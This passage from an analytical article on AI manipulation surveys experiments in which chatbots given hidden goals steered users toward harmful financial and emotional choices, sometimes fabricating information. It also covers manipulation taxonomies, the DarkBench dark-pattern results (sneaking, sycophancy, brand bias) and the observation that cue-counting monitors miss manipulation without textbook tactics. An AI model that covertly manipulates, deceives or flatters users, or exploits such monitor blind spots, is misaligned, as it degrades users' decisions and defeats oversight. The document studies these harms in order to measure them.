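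Each participant worked through three imaginary problems, about either money or emotional difficulties. The financial ones included choosing a fitness tracker within a stated budget. One tracker fitted the user's needs, and the other three had traps: one was suspiciously cheap and available only for pre-order, one had expensive features the user didn't need, and one had a low initial price but a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

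| Decisions | Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3 per cent for the hidden goal and 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent. The gap is large either way.)

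These results are easier than most for an ideal-deviation theorist to use, because the researchers decided in advance which option was best. A user who prefers the subscription tracker after the conversation has moved away from the option her own budget supports. Even the influencer-relative standard gives an answer if we are willing to attribute opinions to the agent, since its instructions specified which option was best for the user and rewarded it for leading her to a different one.

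The emotional problems are less clear-cut. After criticism at work, for example, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful options were avoiding it, venting, and blaming oneself. These rankings follow research on coping, but a person who vents to a friend for an evening has not obviously made a mistake. The participants were also imagining someone else's problem and had no money at stake, so they may have given in more easily than they would in a shop.

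The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from biases. Sabour and colleagues classified the third agent's replies, and in the financial problems the most common tactics were inducing pleasure (29.8 per cent of replies), diversion (23.1) and justification (15.8). Fabricated information appeared in 3.9 per cent. At that rate, an agent that sends ten replies per conversation could fabricate something in about one conversation in three. Some participants probably chose badly because the agent had lied to them.

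Giving the agent a list of tactics added almost nothing to its success and seems to have made it easier to catch. In the financial problems, 28.9 per cent of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the agent with only a hidden goal and none for the neutral agent. So a check that looked only for textbook tactics could miss an agent that was given no tactics but did about as much damage.

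### How developers sort techniques

Developers have mostly approached manipulation through lists. The most detailed is by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They count an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They then sort the means of persuasion into six groups:

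- trust and rapport, such as flattery
- anthropomorphism, such as simulated feelings
- personalization
- deception and lack of transparency
- "manipulative strategies", such as fearmongering and gaslighting
- alteration of the choice environment

The last group includes framing, defaults, anchoring, cherry-picking and the decoy effect, in which a poor third option makes one of the other two look better. A chatbot can anchor someone who asks it for the most important political questions, since the topics it names first may shape what she thinks about next.

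El-Sayed and colleagues recognize that every conversation presents options in some way. They consider this manipulative when, for instance, it exploits biases to "conceal or distract from the most relevant information". That is very close to Noggle's ideal of attention. By this standard, the manager who draws attention to neglected salad would not be manipulating anyone, but the one who uses crisps to draw attention away from it would be. El-Sayed and colleagues rank the six groups by how likely each is to cause harm, and put the choice environment fifth, above only personalization. They say the ranking is not an exact science, but fifth seems too low for a chatbot that can combine the bottom two groups by choosing a frame to suit each patient.

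*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, shows how framing was treated once the list was used for measurement. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Most then discussed it with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction, and the rest read cards that argued for one side. The model was either instructed to use manipulative techniques or given only the goal and told not to deceive.

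The researchers looked for eight "manipulative cues" from the 2024 list: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list doesn't include framing, defaults or anchoring. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation partly as exploiting biases, but they distinguish it from nudging, which they describe as changing how options are presented. The surgeon's sentence seems to fit both descriptions, so the definition doesn't settle whether he is manipulating Beth.

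In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they didn't. But the two versions changed people's opinions on that topic about equally often. The instruction to manipulate did help in some other comparisons, such as getting people to reverse their preference between two supplements. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that maligned other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They conclude that counting cues does not reliably predict how much a model will influence people.

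A shift in people's preferences doesn't show that they were manipulated either, so the researchers call this measure "persuasive efficacy". They invented the funds and supplements, and the model might argue for either of two options. A participant who moved from the stable fund to the risky one may have become more or less reasonable, but the experiment can't show which, because neither fund was the right answer.

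Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, measured something else again. A "dark pattern" is a design that gets people to do what they didn't intend, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. The researchers wrote 660 prompts meant to bring out six kinds of bad behaviour in chatbots, put them to 14 models, and had three of those models judge all the answers. On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48 per cent of cases:

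| Behaviour | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it) | 79% |
| User retention (fostering a false sense of friendship) | 77% |
| Harmful generation (such as advice on committing crimes) | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming to be a person) | 35% |
| Brand bias (favouring the developer's own products) | 29% |
| Sycophancy (dishonestly reinforcing the user's views) | 13% |

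The averages for individual models ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. None of these models is newer than 2024. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The judges were also marking their own answers, and the Gemini judge marked Gemini models more leniently for brand bias than the other two judges did.

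The six categories fit a trickery account of manipulation very unevenly. Sneaking fits well, since a user who relies on an altered summary will have a false belief about what the original said. Harmful generation doesn't belong, because a user who asks for advice on burglary and gets it has not been tricked. Leaving that category out lowers the average only to about 47 per cent. Brand bias depends on the facts, because a chatbot that ranks its maker's product first may be right, in which case the user who believes it is no worse off.

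### Which is easier to measure?

Lists are much easier to use. A language model can check thousands of replies for false urgency overnight, without any human participants. To apply an objective ideal-deviation test to the surgeon's sentence, researchers would need to know the true risk and how Alice and Beth felt about it before and after hearing the sentence.

But a list still depends on ideals to some extent. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, and scapegoating as laying blame unfairly. A judge can't apply these definitions without some idea of how great the danger is and who deserves the blame. To identify "false" urgency, a judge must likewise know whether an offer really ends tonight. Noggle argued against lists in 1996 on the grounds that such entries work because they already specify the direction of the change. A judge that counted every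 mention of danger as fearmongering would object to a chatbot that told a user with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance.

A list of cues works worst on sentences that are true and polite. "Ninety per cent of patients survive" contains no guilt, threat or false promise, so it matches none of the eight cues. Adding "framing" as a ninth cue wouldn't help much, because every statement of the risk has some frame, and the judge would have to flag what the surgeon said to Alice as well as what he said to Beth.

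A list of manipulative tactics can catch some failed attempts that an ideal-deviation test on users would miss. If a chatbot tries to make someone doubt her own perception and she laughs it off, her state of mind is no worse, so a before-and-after test would not detect the attempt. It still counts as manipulative action on Noggle's definition, and a developer would want to know about it before the chatbot tried the same thing on someone more vulnerable.

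Researchers could measure felt risk more directly than they have so far. They might ask Alice to imagine drawing a ball from a bag of a hundred, where a black ball means death. She would then say how many black balls would make the draw feel as dangerous as the operation. If she said 20 before talking to a chatbot and 12 afterwards, the chatbot would have reduced her error. The answers would be rough, but they would distinguish Alice from Beth.

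They could also test the chatbot without patients by adapting Klenk's idea of asking what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. They would give it the same facts twice, once with a reward when patients agree to the operation and once with a reward when they refuse. If it quoted survival the first time and deaths the second, it would be choosing the frame for its effect. This would show that it chose its wording without regard to whether it helped patients judge the risk, though not which patients the wording misled.

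*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses random selection to get round the lack of a correct answer in shopping. Participants browsed a real catalogue of e-books and chose one to keep, without knowing that the researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". In one condition, a chatbot showed the sponsored books first with neutral descriptions, like the cafeteria putting arbitrarily chosen food at eye level. In another, it argued for them. In a third, participants received a warning and could see which books were sponsored. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so quality could not explain the result if people picked them much more than a fifth of the time.

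Participants also chose again after learning about the sponsorship. A reader who switched books had probably relied on the false belief that the chatbot was impartial. A reader who kept her book is harder to classify. She may have liked it all along, or the chatbot's praise may still have been influencing her judgement, just as the survival rate could still influence Beth's after the surgeon had explained himself.
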